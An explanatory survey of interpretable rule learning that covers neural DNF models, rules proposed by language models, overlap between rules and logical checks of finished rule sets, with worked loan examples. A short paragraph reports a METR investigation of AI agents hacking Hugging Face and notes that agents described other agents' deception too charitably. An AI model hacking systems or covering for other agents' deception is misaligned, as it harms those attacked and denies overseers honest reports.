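Neural networks learn by making many small changes to numerical weights, which is impossible with a condition that is simply in or out of a rule. A neural DNF model therefore replaces "and" and "or" with smooth approximations. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, use one layer of soft "and" units, which act as rules, followed by a layer of soft "or" units. Each input x is 1 for true and −1 for false, and a unit computes

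output = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), with b = δ × (max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|).

A positive output means true. Setting δ to 1 gives an "and" unit, and setting it to −1 gives an "or" unit. Suppose an "and" unit has weight 6 on L, 6 on D and 0 on N. Then b = 6 − 12 = −6. If L and D are both true, the sum inside the tanh is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the output is positive. If only one is true, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, so the output is negative. With δ = −1, b becomes +6, and one true input is enough to make the output positive. A negative weight stands for a negated condition.

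Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty of |w| × |6 − |w|| for each weight w. The penalty pushes weights between −3 and 3 towards 0, which removes the condition, and pushes larger weights towards 6 or −6, depending on their sign. The same training run can also learn thresholds for numeric features, so they don't have to be chosen in advance from deciles. It compares a feature x with its threshold t using the soft comparison tanh((x − t)/T), which starts out gradual and becomes sharper as T falls.

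After training, the weights have to be converted into logical rules. The usual method sets weights with magnitudes below a chosen cutoff to 0 and rounds the rest to 6 or −6. This can greatly reduce accuracy because one unit can represent something more complicated than one rule.

Suppose an "and" unit has weight 6 on D and 2 on each of L and N, so that b = 6 − 10 = −4. It gives these sums:

| Applicant has | Sum | Unit's output |
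|---|---|---|
| D, L and N | 6 | true |
| D and L only | 2 | true |
| D and N only | 2 | true |
| D only | −2 | false |
| L and N only | −6 | false |

The unit is true exactly when the applicant has a large debt and at least one of the other two features, so this single unit is equivalent to the two-rule loan set and makes the same 28 errors. No cutoff recovers the two rules. A cutoff above 2 leaves only D, which makes 48 errors, and a lower cutoff gives D∧L∧N, which makes 64.

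Baugh and colleagues call such a unit entangled and split it into several rules. A unit is true if the weights of its unmet conditions add up to less than half the largest weight. Here that limit is 3. L and N each have weight 2, so either one may fail but not both, and D may never fail. Leaving out L gives the rule D∧N, and leaving out N gives L∧D. Together, the two rules match the unit on every possible input.

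Splitting reduced the drop in F1 score caused by the conversion to logic on nine of ten datasets. The table shows the drop for five of them.

| Dataset | Rounding | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Monk | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Car | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Diabetes indicators | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Some loss remains because the method splits only the "and" units. An "or" unit can rely on the exact strength of its inputs. For example, two half-true rules may together be enough to activate it, and this information is lost when each rule becomes simply true or false. The splitting time can also grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a unit, so the method works best when training has already removed most of them. Anyone who uses such a network should report the accuracy of the final rules, since the network's accuracy is that of a model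 the reader never sees.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can propose a rule using what it already knows about the subject. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, test this with a learner called CLIPPER. They take an older rule learner, SLIPPER, and replace its search for each rule with a request to a language model. Both use boosting, which gives more weight to the examples that the current rules handle badly. CLIPPER works as follows:

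1. Give the default prediction (negative) a weight that reflects how common the negative class is.
2. Draw up to 100 training examples, favouring those with high weights, and ask the model for one conjunction, written as a short Python function.
3. Run the function on all the training examples. If it covers positives with total weight p and negatives with total weight q, the rule's own weight is ½ ln(p/q), with a small correction to avoid dividing by zero.
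4. Keep the rule if √p − √q is high enough. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default's weight.
5. Lower the weights of the positives that a new rule covers, raise those of the negatives it covers, and return to step 2.

To classify a new case, the program adds the default's weight to the weights of the rules that match it, and predicts positive if the sum is above zero. The language model is no longer involved. Aiolli and colleagues point out that a DNF rule set is also a weighted vote, in which every rule has weight 1 and the default has weight −½. CLIPPER's weights can vary, so its votes are not always equivalent to a DNF rule set.

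In the loan example, the default starts at −0.20. If the model proposes L∧D, the rule gets a weight of 1.25. If it then proposes D∧N, the program first moves the default to −0.51 instead of accepting the rule, then accepts the rule in the next round with a weight of 0.81. Either rule alone outweighs the default, so the vote gives the same predictions as the DNF rule set.

But suppose the model later adds D, after another adjustment moves the default to −0.70. D gets a weight of only 0.20, so an applicant who matches only D, the large-debt rule, scores −0.50 and is not flagged. Someone who read the three rules as a DNF would flag 30 more applicants, 25 of whom repaid. Reading the rules as a DNF is safe only if every rule that can fire alone outweighs the default.

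Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, on seven tabular datasets. With 1,200 training examples and both learners limited to samples of 100 per round, CLIPPER had an average test error of 22.5% and SLIPPER 23.4%. The sample limit matters because ordinary search can easily process the full training set. The next table shows test error in percent when the search has no sample limit and the language model can query how many examples a draft rule covers in the full data.

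| Source of rules | Method | 100 examples | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Boosting | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Language model | Covering | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Language model | All rules at once | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| Search | Boosting | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Search | Covering | 26.7 | 24.6 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

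The language model is better with 100 or 250 examples, and boosted search is better with 600 or more. Adding the best single condition for each column to the prompt helps the model. With these hints, CLIPPER beat full-data SLIPPER at all nine training sizes except 2,000. For someone who wants a DNF rule set, the most useful result may be that the language model did about as well with plain covering, which needs no weights. Asking it for the whole rule set at once gave the highest error of its three methods at every size, and stopped improving after 250 examples.

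Some of the model's advantage comes from column names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all names with meaningless identifiers, the error with 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8% across eight datasets. The names may help the model apply general knowledge, such as that education tends to raise income, but the model may also have seen these well-known public datasets in training. A text dataset whose labels were published after the model's training cutoff gives cleaner evidence. With 750 examples from it, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%.

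The rule sets were short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the setting. Even a short set can be hard to read if its rules are complicated. The model is prompted to write a simple conjunction, but the program accepts any Python test. For text, the model may write regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings and take some practice to read.

General coding agents were about as accurate as CLIPPER but cost more than its roughly four cents per run. With 250 examples, the best agents had error rates of about 23%, compared with 23.5% for CLIPPER. The agents often wrote their own search programs instead of rules, and some tried to download existing rule learners.

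RuleChef instead asks a language model for a small set of rules and then has the model revise them to correct mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared it with CLIPPER on five types of bank customer query, using the same small model for both. RuleChef's error stayed between 35% and 40% with 100 or more examples, while CLIPPER's reached 8% with 200. RuleChef's rules labelled only about half of the queries, because its revisions usually replaced the first rules with one broad pattern per type. A stronger model might make better revisions.

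*RLIE* (Yang, Xu et al., 2025) has a language model write up to ten rules in plain English, such as that surprising headlines attract more readers. A language model judges whether each rule favours the positive class, favours the negative class or doesn't apply to a text, and logistic regression combines the judgements. The method then shows the model the 20 worst errors and asks for new or better rules. It discards rules that apply to less than 20% of the training texts, so, like a support threshold, it can miss rare but reliable patterns.

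In one task, detecting AI-written text, the regression was 90.7% accurate. Accuracy fell to 85.2% when the language model was given the same rules and weights and made the final decision itself. The regression is also easier to check, but its inputs are still a language model's judgements, and each needs the same tests as any other feature a model produces.

In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses statistical summaries and medical background knowledge to write a complete program for a clinical prediction. The model then makes small edits in response to errors, and the system keeps the valid versions. When a hospital starts recording a new measurement, the model can revise the old program instead of starting again. The programs can branch or add up scores, so they are often not DNF rule sets, but a reviewer can compare two versions line by line.

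*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Kumar and colleagues at the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The investigators used simple text patterns to classify messages. They explain that they did not want AI agents to classify the messages directly because the agents tended to describe other agents' deception too charitably.

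### Which search to use

For up to a couple of thousand examples and a hundred or so binary features, it makes sense to try an exact method first. It often finishes at this size, and only an exact method can prove that no better rule set exists. If it doesn't finish, column generation may still provide a lower bound on the loss. If a greedy rule set's loss is close to that bound, further search can improve it only slightly.

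With tens of thousands of examples or more, RIPPER is a good algorithm to try first because it is fast and widely available. Results vary between implementations, so a poor score may be due to the software. If the rules are accurate but too numerous, submodular selection with a limit on the number of rules is a sensible next step. Another is to use RIPPER's rules as the starting point for an integer program, which improved accuracy on the Adult dataset.

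Even when the full space of rules is far too large to search exactly, an integer program can often find the best selection from a shortlist of about a thousand candidates and prove that it is optimal. The proof doesn't cover rules missing from the list, so the list should combine several sources, such as mined conjunctions, tree branches and RIPPER's rules.

Neural DNF models are most useful when the features also have to be learned, for example from images. For an ordinary table with sensible yes/no columns, they add a conversion step that can lose accuracy, and they offer no guarantee.

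Language models are most promising for text, and for tables with a few hundred examples and meaningful column names. Their rules can also go on the shortlist, from which the integer program selects a plain DNF rule set without using CLIPPER's weights. A bad rule from the language model can therefore do harm only if it happens to fit the training data.

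## Measuring and limiting overlap between rules

In the loan example, L∧D and D∧N both apply to the 20 applicants who have a late payment, a large debt and a new account. Both rules predict default, so the overlap doesn't change any prediction. Overlap is a more serious problem when the rules disagree.

When overlapping rules conflict, the prediction depends on a tie-break. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that without one, the rules don't define a function, because one input can have two outputs. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that a tie-break gives the rules a hidden order. When we added a rule that predicts repayment for anyone with no late payment, it took precedence over D∧N because its F1 score was higher. D∧N then meant "large debt and new account, unless a rule with a higher F1 score also fires". Yang and van Leeuwen consider this hidden order harder to trace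 than the order of a decision list, which is visible on the page.

Conflicts also make explanations unreliable. Siala and colleagues prove that when a rule fires, its conditions guarantee the prediction, provided that no rule for another class can fire at the same time. A DNF rule set always meets this requirement.

A DNF rule set therefore has only the milder problem. When two rules match the same person, it is unclear which one is responsible for the correct or incorrect prediction, and a reader can't tell from the coverage counts what effect deleting one would have.

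### Making the loan rules disjoint

L∧D flags 45 defaulters and D∧N flags 34, but together they flag 61 rather than 79 because 18 defaulters match both rules. We can remove this double counting by replacing D∧N with ¬L∧D∧N, so that applicants who matched both rules now match only L∧D.

| Rule set | Rule | Applicants covered | Defaulters among them | Flags lost if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | L∧D | 50 | 45 | 30 |
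| | D∧N | 40 | 34 | 20 |
| Disjoint | L∧D | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| | ¬L∧D∧N | 20 | 16 | 20 |

The predictions stay the same, and the rules' correct flags now add up to the total (45 + 16 = 61). Removing a rule would also remove exactly as many flags as it covers. Complexity rises from 6 to 7, and Hamming loss falls from 30 to 28.

The new rule's condition ¬L is redundant and can mislead readers in the same way as the identical path in the decision tree. The rule is also less useful as a general statement about people with large debts and new accounts, because it describes only those whom L∧D does not cover.

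The disjoint version also doesn't show which rule is responsible for the 18 shared defaulters. We could have kept D∧N and changed the other rule to L∧D∧¬N instead, and the counts would have been 34 + 27. Both splits give the same predictions and have the same complexity, so which rule is credited with the 18 depends only on which one we chose to leave unchanged.

A learner can weigh these considerations by adding a penalty μ for each person who matches more than one rule, so that it minimises errors + λ × complexity + μ × shared people. The overlapping set scores 28 + 6λ + 20μ and the disjoint set scores 28 + 7λ, so the disjoint set is better when 20μ exceeds λ. With λ = 1, any μ above 0.05 is enough. If the learner uses Hamming loss, the disjoint set's loss is lower by 2, so it is better when 20μ + 2 exceeds λ.

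An overlap cost may also remove a rule instead of separating it from the others. With λ = 3.5 and no overlap cost, the overlapping set has the best (lowest) score, 49, compared with 50.5 for L∧D alone and 52.5 for the disjoint set. Setting μ to 0.1 raises the overlapping set's score to 51, so the learner keeps only L∧D, and errors rise from 28 to 40. This is worth checking for before penalizing overlap that doesn't affect predictions.

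### Ways to count overlap

The simplest measure is the number of people who match more than one rule, which is 20 for the loans. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead average over pairs of rules, using the share of the data that each pair has in common. Here there is one pair, and it shares 20 of 200 applicants, or 10%. (Their formula as printed also counts each rule's overlap with itself. That must be a slip, since the measure could then be zero only if no rule covered anyone.)

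Another measure is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of people both rules cover to the number at least one covers. For the loans it is 1 − 20/70 ≈ 0.71, and disjoint rules have a distance of 1.

Averages over pairs of rules can be misleading when there are many rules. *Diverse Rule Sets* (Zhang and Gionis, 2020) reports that CN2, a classic rule learner, learned about 100 rules on the Avila dataset with an average Jaccard distance of 0.98, which suggests almost no overlap. But about 13,000 of the 16,348 records matched more than one rule. A hundred rules form almost 5,000 pairs, and most of those pairs have few records in common, so the average hides how often a record matches several rules. The number of records that match several rules is usually more useful to a reader.

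### Interpretable decision sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues were early in making low overlap an explicit goal of learning. Their method, interpretable decision sets, first mines conjunctions that cover at least 1% of the data and pairs each with every class. It then searches for the subset of these rules that maximises a weighted sum of seven terms. In the table, N is the number of examples, s is the number of mined conjunctions and M is the length of the longest one.

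| Term | What it favours |
|---|---|
| s − number of rules | few rules |
| M × s − total number of conditions | short rules |
| N × s² − overlap between rules of the same class, summed over pairs | little overlap where rules agree |
| N × s² − overlap between rules of different classes, summed over pairs | little conflicting overlap |
| number of classes with at least one rule | a description of every class |
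| N × s − wrongly covered examples, summed over rules | precise rules |
| number of examples that at least one rule covers correctly | high coverage |

The total is submodular, which lets the method use an algorithm called smooth local search:

1. Start with an empty collection A.
2. Draw many random rule sets, including each candidate in A with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3.
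3. Use these samples to estimate how much each candidate raises or lowers the total on average.
4. Add a candidate to A if it clearly helps, or remove one that clearly hurts, and return to step 2.
5. When nothing more changes, produce two rule sets and keep the better one. One is another random draw with the same probabilities. The other consists of every candidate that is not in A.

The expected total is at least about 2/5 of the best possible. This guarantee is weak because the large constants in the table, which keep the terms from being negative, make 2/5 of the best total very easy to reach. The constants add the same amount to every rule set's total, so they don't affect which one is best.

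The loans show how easy. There are 200 applicants and 26 conjunctions of up to three conditions, all of which meet the 1% threshold. If all seven weights are 1, the empty rule set scores

26 + 78 + 135,200 + 135,200 + 0 + 5,200 + 0 = 275,704.

Adding rules can improve only the two terms that are zero for the empty set, by at most 2 and 200. The empty set therefore scores at least 99.9% of the maximum, while the guarantee requires only 40%. The two-rule set L∧D and D∧N scores 275,729, which is 25 points more than the empty set. The guarantee would exclude the empty set only if the weight on coverage were over 2,000 times the other weights.

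The constants are, if anything, too small. The same conjunction can appear once for each class, so a decision set can have more than s rules. This makes the first term negative, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. Larger constants would make the assumption hold but weaken the guarantee further.

The last step of the search is also odd. With 1,000 candidates, the random draw contains at least 333 rules on average, and the alternative is short only if A contains nearly all the candidates. This procedure seems unlikely to produce the 12-rule set that Lakkaraju and colleagues report, unless the list of candidates was very short. Filip and Kliegr (2019) reimplemented the method in *PyIDS* and found that repeated runs could return quite different rule sets. They mention that the original code also includes a deterministic search, which may be what most users should run.

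Filip and Kliegr also found the seven weights hard to set by hand because the terms have very different scales. Their version was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original code, but it still could not handle public datasets of the size used in the original experiments.

Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights automatically. They searched for the highest AUC on held-out data among rule sets that met fixed limits, including an overlap of at most 0.10 and at most 15 rules. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.) They then removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed, using records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases:

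| Version | AUC | Overlap | Conditions per rule | Rules | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven terms | 61.19 | 0.09 | 3.17 | 12 | 6 |
| No overlap terms | 61.02 | 0.16 | 3.54 | 11 | 6 |
| No terms for size or length | 63.64 | 0.04 | 6.88 | 14 | 6 |
| No term for describing every class | 59.28 | 0.01 | 3.09 | 10 | 5 |
| No precision term | 51.26 | 0.09 | 3.19 | 12 | 6 |
| No coverage term | 53.38 | 0.10 | 3.18 | 11 | 6 |

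On these data, the overlap terms cut overlap by almost half, from 0.16 to 0.09, and hardly change AUC.

Removing the terms for size and length lowers overlap to 0.04, even though the overlap terms are unchanged, and makes the rules twice as long. Longer rules cover fewer people, so they overlap less often. Sparsity and low overlap therefore partly conflict, as with the extra condition ¬L in the loan example. The lowest overlap came from leaving out a rare blood cancer, which doesn't make the rules better for a doctor.

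Lakkaraju and colleagues removed both overlap terms together, so we can't tell whether the terms mainly prevented conflicts or overlap between rules that agree. The overlap they report, 0.09, is probably the share of patients who matched more than one rule, not the result of their formula. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so by the formula, 0.09 would put the average patient in about six overlapping pairs. But 13% of patients matched no rule, and the default or the tie-break decided at most 22% of cases, so at most about 9% of patients can have matched several rules. Those patients could produce that average only if nearly all of them matched all 12 rules.

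### Diverse rule sets

Zhang and Gionis give each rule a quality score and reward selections whose rules cover different people. They maximise

total quality + w × sum of the Jaccard distances between all pairs of rules,

with a limit on the number of rules. A rule's quality is the square root of the number of examples it covers correctly, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class shares among the people it covers and the class shares overall. The divergence is zero if the rule's group looks like everyone else and grows as the two differ.

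For the loans, L∧D has a quality of 3.69 and D∧N has 2.52. Together they score 6.22 + 0.71w. Replacing L∧D with L∧D∧¬N lowers its quality to 2.86 but makes the rules disjoint, for a score of 5.38 + w. The disjoint pair scores higher when w exceeds 2.9. Zhang and Gionis set w to the highest quality among a sample of rules. That would be 3.69 here if the sample included L∧D, so the disjoint pair would score higher under their method.

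The distance depends only on which cases the rules cover. The method therefore penalizes an overlap between two rules that predict the same class as much as an equally large overlap between rules that predict different classes, which makes it stricter than a DNF rule set needs.

The method builds the rule set greedily. Instead of mining a huge list of candidate rules in advance, it samples new ones in each round, favouring rules that cover many uncovered positives, few uncovered negatives and few people whom earlier rules already cover. After the last round, a further greedy pass chooses from all the candidates sampled so far, and the method keeps the better of the two rule sets. That rule set's score is at least half that of the best selection from those candidates.

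Here the empty set scores zero, so it can't meet the guarantee, but a useless rule set still can. Forty rules form 780 pairs, so 40 disjoint rules with no quality would score 780w. If w is the highest quality of any rule, the best possible score for 40 rules is 820w. The useless set would reach 95% of that, so meeting the guarantee is almost no evidence of accuracy.

Even so, the method was much more accurate than its rivals on some datasets. The next table shows its results on Cardio, which has 2,126 records in three classes. CBA is a classifier that selects its rules from frequent patterns. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the classes, so random guessing gives about 0.33.

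| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Balanced accuracy | Records matching several rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse rule sets | 48 | 9.3 | 0.71 | 81 |
| CN2 | 48 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1,695 |
| CBA | 100 | 4.8 | 0.56 | 1,424 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1,377 |

The drawback is again the length of the rules, as Zhang and Gionis acknowledge. The 48 diverse rules contain about 450 conditions, more than twice as many as CN2's rules. The result for interpretable decision sets is weak evidence about that approach in general, because the original code was too slow to handle more than a few hundred candidates and its weights were hard to tune.

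Zhang and Gionis also ran their own method with w set to 0. On Cardio, balanced accuracy fell to 0.50, but the number of rules also fell to 22, compared with 46 at a moderate w. Some of the benefit of diversity may therefore come from having more rules.

They also point out that no two rules can be disjoint if all their conditions are plain features, because an example with every feature would satisfy every rule. Two rules are certain to be disjoint only if one requires something the other excludes, for example if one requires N and the other ¬N, or if they require different categories from the same column.

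### Accepting overlap where rules agree

Yang and van Leeuwen take the opposite view of overlap between rules that agree. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) introduced their truly unordered rule sets, in which rules give probabilities instead of classes and no rule has priority. If one rule applies, the prediction is the share of each class among the training examples it covers. If several apply, the prediction is the share of each class among the training examples that at least one of them covers.

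| Applicants who match | Predicted chance of default | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| only L∧D | 45/50 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% |
| only D∧N | 34/40 = 85% | 16/20 = 80% |
| both | 61/70 = 87% | 18/20 = 90% |
| neither | 19/130 = 15% | 19/130 = 15% |

The prediction for the shared group is the combined group's rate of 87%, not its own default rate of 90%, because the 90% comes from only 20 people. In larger rule sets, many shared groups are even smaller. Giving the shared group its own rate would also add an unprinted rule, and the printed percentages would no longer apply to everyone who meets the conditions.

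By design, the predictions become poor when rules disagree. For example, D∧N shares 20 applicants with the rule for applicants who have no late payment, of whom 23% defaulted. The two rules together cover 130 people, 33% of whom defaulted, so the model would predict 33% for the 20 shared applicants, even though 80% of them defaulted.

The learner minimises a description length in bits, and such errors increase that length. Yang and van Leeuwen prove an exact formula for the extra bits that overlap adds, compared with a model that gives each of the separate groups its own probability. By that formula, the overlap between L∧D and D∧N adds about 0.4 bits on the 200 loans, and the conflicting overlap adds about 21 bits. The increase is zero only if all the groups have the same class probabilities. They also prove a lower bound on the increase when two rules disagree strongly, their overlap is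 large and the groups within each rule are fairly uniform.

In tests on 31 datasets, the learned rules had no overlap on eight. On most of the others, rules that fired together gave nearly the same probabilities. When Yang and van Leeuwen picked one of the firing rules at random for each case, AUC (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by less than 0.01, even where many cases matched several rules. CN2's results changed noticeably more. A user can therefore usually quote any rule that fires as the explanation, though overlapping rules disagreed more on the waveform, magic and drybeans datasets.

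Interpretable decision sets and diverse rule sets had much lower AUC in these tests, and Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that minimising overlap too strictly may hurt predictions. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, since the methods differ in many other ways and the competing methods used default settings. CN2, which isn't designed to limit overlap during learning, had the best AUC on 11 datasets, the same number as the new method.

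This approach is also relevant to a DNF rule set that prints a precision next to each rule. The rules all predict the same class, but an applicant who matches both loan rules sees two precisions, 90% and 85%. The lender could quote 87% or the range, and the difference hardly matters here. If the precisions were 95% and 55%, the reader would need to know which one to believe.

### Overlap that the data don't show

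The methods so far count overlap in the training data, but two rules that share no training examples can still both apply to a future case. Suppose one loan rule predicts default for applicants with a late payment and a debt above $5,000, and another predicts repayment for homeowners with a new account. If none of the 200 applicants meets all four conditions, the measured overlap is zero. But a later applicant could meet all four, and the prediction would then depend on the tie-break.

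If 1% of all applicants match both rules, a sample of 200 will include none of them about 13% of the time. If the sample includes none, it is only unlikely that the true share is above 1.5%. Even that bound is too optimistic if the learner chose the rules because they didn't overlap on those 200 people.

In *A SAT-Based Approach to Learn Explainable Decision Sets*, Ignatiev, Pereira and colleagues (2018) criticised existing learners partly for how they handle overlap, and used SAT solvers to give stronger guarantees. Siala and colleagues count two rules as overlapping if any valid input could satisfy both. By this definition, they found that about 50% of the pairs of rules with different classes could conflict in 127 decision sets from the Orange software package. For Boomer, which learns boosted rules, the share was 99%.

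These numbers are high partly because the rules are short. Orange's rules had at most five conditions, and two short rules about unrelated features can nearly always fire together, since nothing in one excludes the other. Boomer combines the votes of rules that fire together, so it is designed to allow conflicts. The percentages also count pairs of rules rather than people, so a pair that conflicts only on a combination of features nobody will ever have counts as much as a pair that conflicts on one in ten applicants.

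The two definitions have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to report both for rules that predict several classes. The count on data estimates how often the tie-break will determine the prediction, and a logical test finds conflicts that don't appear in the data. For a DNF rule set, the count on data is usually enough, because an overlap that didn't appear in the data can't change the prediction.

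### Overlap when rules add up

An additive rule model computes a score by summing the weights of all the rules that fire, so overlap matters even between rules that push the score in the same direction. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) examined three such methods on five datasets.

RuleFit takes its rules from an ensemble of trees. On a dataset of crab measurements, it learned two rules that use the same three variables with slightly different thresholds. Each rule covers 38 training cases, and both cover 36 of the same cases. One has a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. A reader who looked only at the second rule would think these crabs get a higher score, but nearly all of them get −1.06 from the pair. Up to 35 RuleFit rules fired on a single case, and the average per case ranged from about 7 to 19 across the datasets. Each rule was readable, but tracing one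 prediction meant adding up many small and partly opposing effects.

Krishnamoorthy's remedy is to build several small trees and allow each original variable in only one of them. A strict version, which extends this restriction to terms outside the trees, lowered AUC by an average of 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. He counted the conditions a reviewer must read but did not test the models with reviewers, and he says such tests are still needed.

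He describes the resulting rules as non-overlapping, but this doesn't mean they are disjoint. One rule from every tree fires on each case, so several rules still contribute to each prediction. Two rules that share no variables can nearly always fire together, because neither can exclude the other. The loan rules L∧D and ¬L∧D∧N share two variables, and they are disjoint because one requires L to be true and the other requires it to be false.

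### The price of full disjointness

Making the loan rules disjoint took only one extra condition. In other cases it can take exponentially many extra rules. Suppose there are n pairs of features, and a case is positive if both features in at least one pair are present:

(x₁∧y₁) ∨ (x₂∧y₂) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ∧yₙ).

This rule set has n rules with two conditions each. Any disjoint rule set that makes the same predictions on all possible inputs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 rules.

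For n = 2, that means three rules instead of two:

- x₁∧y₁
- ¬x₁∧x₂∧y₂
- x₁∧¬y₁∧x₂∧y₂

The original second rule, x₂∧y₂, must exclude the cases that x₁∧y₁ covers. x₁∧y₁ is false when x₁ is absent, or when x₁ is present and y₁ is absent, so the second rule must be split into two, one for each possibility. This doubles the complexity from 6 to 12.

We can see why two disjoint rules can't be enough by writing the predictions as a table with a row for each combination of x features and a column for each combination of y features. An entry is 1 if the case is positive.

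| | no y | only y₂ | only y₁ | y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **no x** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **only x₂** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **only x₁** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x₁ and x₂** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is called an intersection matrix because an entry is 1 when the set of pairs whose x is present intersects the set of pairs whose y is present. The proof compares its rank with the rank of a single rule. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a linear combination of the others.

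1. A rule's x conditions select some rows, and its y conditions select some columns. The rule fires exactly where these rows and columns cross. A matrix with ones there and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, because all its nonzero rows are identical.
2. If k disjoint rules give the right predictions, every 1 in the full matrix belongs to exactly one rule. The full matrix is therefore the sum of k matrices of rank 1, so its rank is at most k. (With overlapping rules, the sum would contain entries of 2 or more, and this step would fail.)
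3. It remains to find the rank of the full matrix. Swap its zeros and ones and call the result Zₙ. For one pair, Z₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are independent.
4. With one more pair, Zₙ₊₁ consists of four blocks. Three are copies of Zₙ, and the one in which both new features are present is all zeros. Suppose we combine the columns, with coefficients u for the left half and v for the right half, and get zero everywhere. The bottom half gives Zₙu = 0, so u = 0 if Zₙ has full rank. The top half then gives Zₙv = 0, so v = 0 as well. Thus Zₙ₊₁ also has full rank, and by induction Zₙ has rank 2ⁿ for every n.
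5. The full matrix is a matrix of ones minus Zₙ. The matrix of ones has rank 1, so subtracting Zₙ from it leaves a rank of at least 2ⁿ − 1. Hence k is at least 2ⁿ − 1.

The bound is exact because the construction for n = 2 extends to more pairs. The first pair needs one rule, and each of the two ways it can fail needs a full set of rules for the remaining pairs, so the number of rules grows as 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. For ten pairs, the ordinary rule set has 10 rules and a complexity of 30, while the disjoint version has 1,023 rules and a complexity of 15,360.

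The same bound applies to decision trees, because the paths that end in a positive leaf form a disjoint rule set. A tree for ten pairs therefore needs at least 1,023 positive leaves. A decision list needs only ten rules and a final "else", because each rule applies only when no earlier rule matches. This makes the extra conditions unnecessary, but the reader has to keep track of the order.

Real rule sets are rarely this bad. The loan rules were easy to separate because they share the condition D and have only one other condition each. The bound also requires identical predictions on every possible input, whereas a learner may accept a few changed predictions or ignore combinations that can't occur. Still, the bound makes it risky to forbid all overlap in advance. When complexity is limited, a learner that must avoid all overlap may have to give up accurate rules whose overlap would have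 been harmless.

A simpler solution is to leave harmless overlap alone and print two numbers next to each rule, showing how many people it covers and how many of those no other rule covers. For L∧D these are 50 and 30, and for D∧N they are 40 and 20. The second number is how many applicants would lose their flag if someone deleted the rule. Deleting several rules at once requires a new count, because applicants who match more than one of the deleted rules but none of the remaining ones would lose their flags too.

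## Checking a finished rule set

The following five checks, done in order, test whether people can safely read the rules one at a time and whether the rules will hold for new cases, since a low training error doesn't show either.

| Step | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Test every pair of rules that predict different classes | Can one case match two rules that disagree? |
| 2. Compare each rule with the others for its class | Can we delete the whole rule without losing anything? |
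| 3. Test each condition in each remaining rule | Can we shorten the rule without changing what the set covers? |
| 4. Look for an input that matches no rule | Does the default ever decide a prediction? |
| 5. Count each rule's cases in held-out data | How often does the rule apply to new cases, and how often is it right? |

The first four checks are questions of logic, and their answers hold for every possible input. The fifth needs data that was not used to learn the rules. A DNF rule set does not need the first check, because all its rules predict the same class.

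### The logical checks on four rules

Siala and colleagues give tests for the first four steps and illustrate them with an artificial decision set:

| Rule | Conditions | Class |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | salary above 0, size not 140, age above 10, colour blue, weight above 80 | 1 |
| R2 | salary above 0, size 140 | 1 |
| R3 | salary above 0, weight above 90 | 1 |
| R4 | size above 120, weight below 85 | 0 |

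Background constraints define which inputs are possible. Here, people have a salary if and only if they are at least 18. The other constraints relate values of the same feature: a size of 140 is above 120, a weight above 90 is at least 85, and a weight of at least 85 is above 80.

To test two rules for a conflict, a SAT solver looks for an input that satisfies the constraints and all the conditions of both rules. Only R4 predicts class 0, so there are three pairs to test. R3 and R4 can't conflict, because a weight above 90 can't be below 85. R1 and R4 can conflict, for example on a 30-year-old with a salary, size 130, colour blue and weight 82. R2 and R4 can also conflict, for example at size 140 and weight 70, though Siala and colleagues mention only the other two pairs.

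A rule is redundant if the other rules for its class already cover all its cases. To check this, the solver looks for a case that matches the rule and none of the others. Siala and colleagues call R3 redundant, but this is true only if the colour is always blue. Someone with a salary, size 150, colour red and weight 95 matches R3 and no other rule. Without R3, that person would get the default prediction.

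A redundant condition can be of two types:

- It is locally redundant if the rest of the rule already implies it. In R1, "age above 10" adds nothing, because anyone with a salary is at least 18. (The solver also needs to know that 18 is above 10, which the listed constraints leave out.)
- It is globally redundant if deleting it makes the rule cover more cases, but other rules for the same class already cover them. Without "size not 140", R1 would also fire at size 140, where R2 fires anyway.

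Siala and colleagues prove that every redundant condition belongs to one of these types. Deleting both from R1 leaves three conditions: a salary, the colour blue and a weight above 80.

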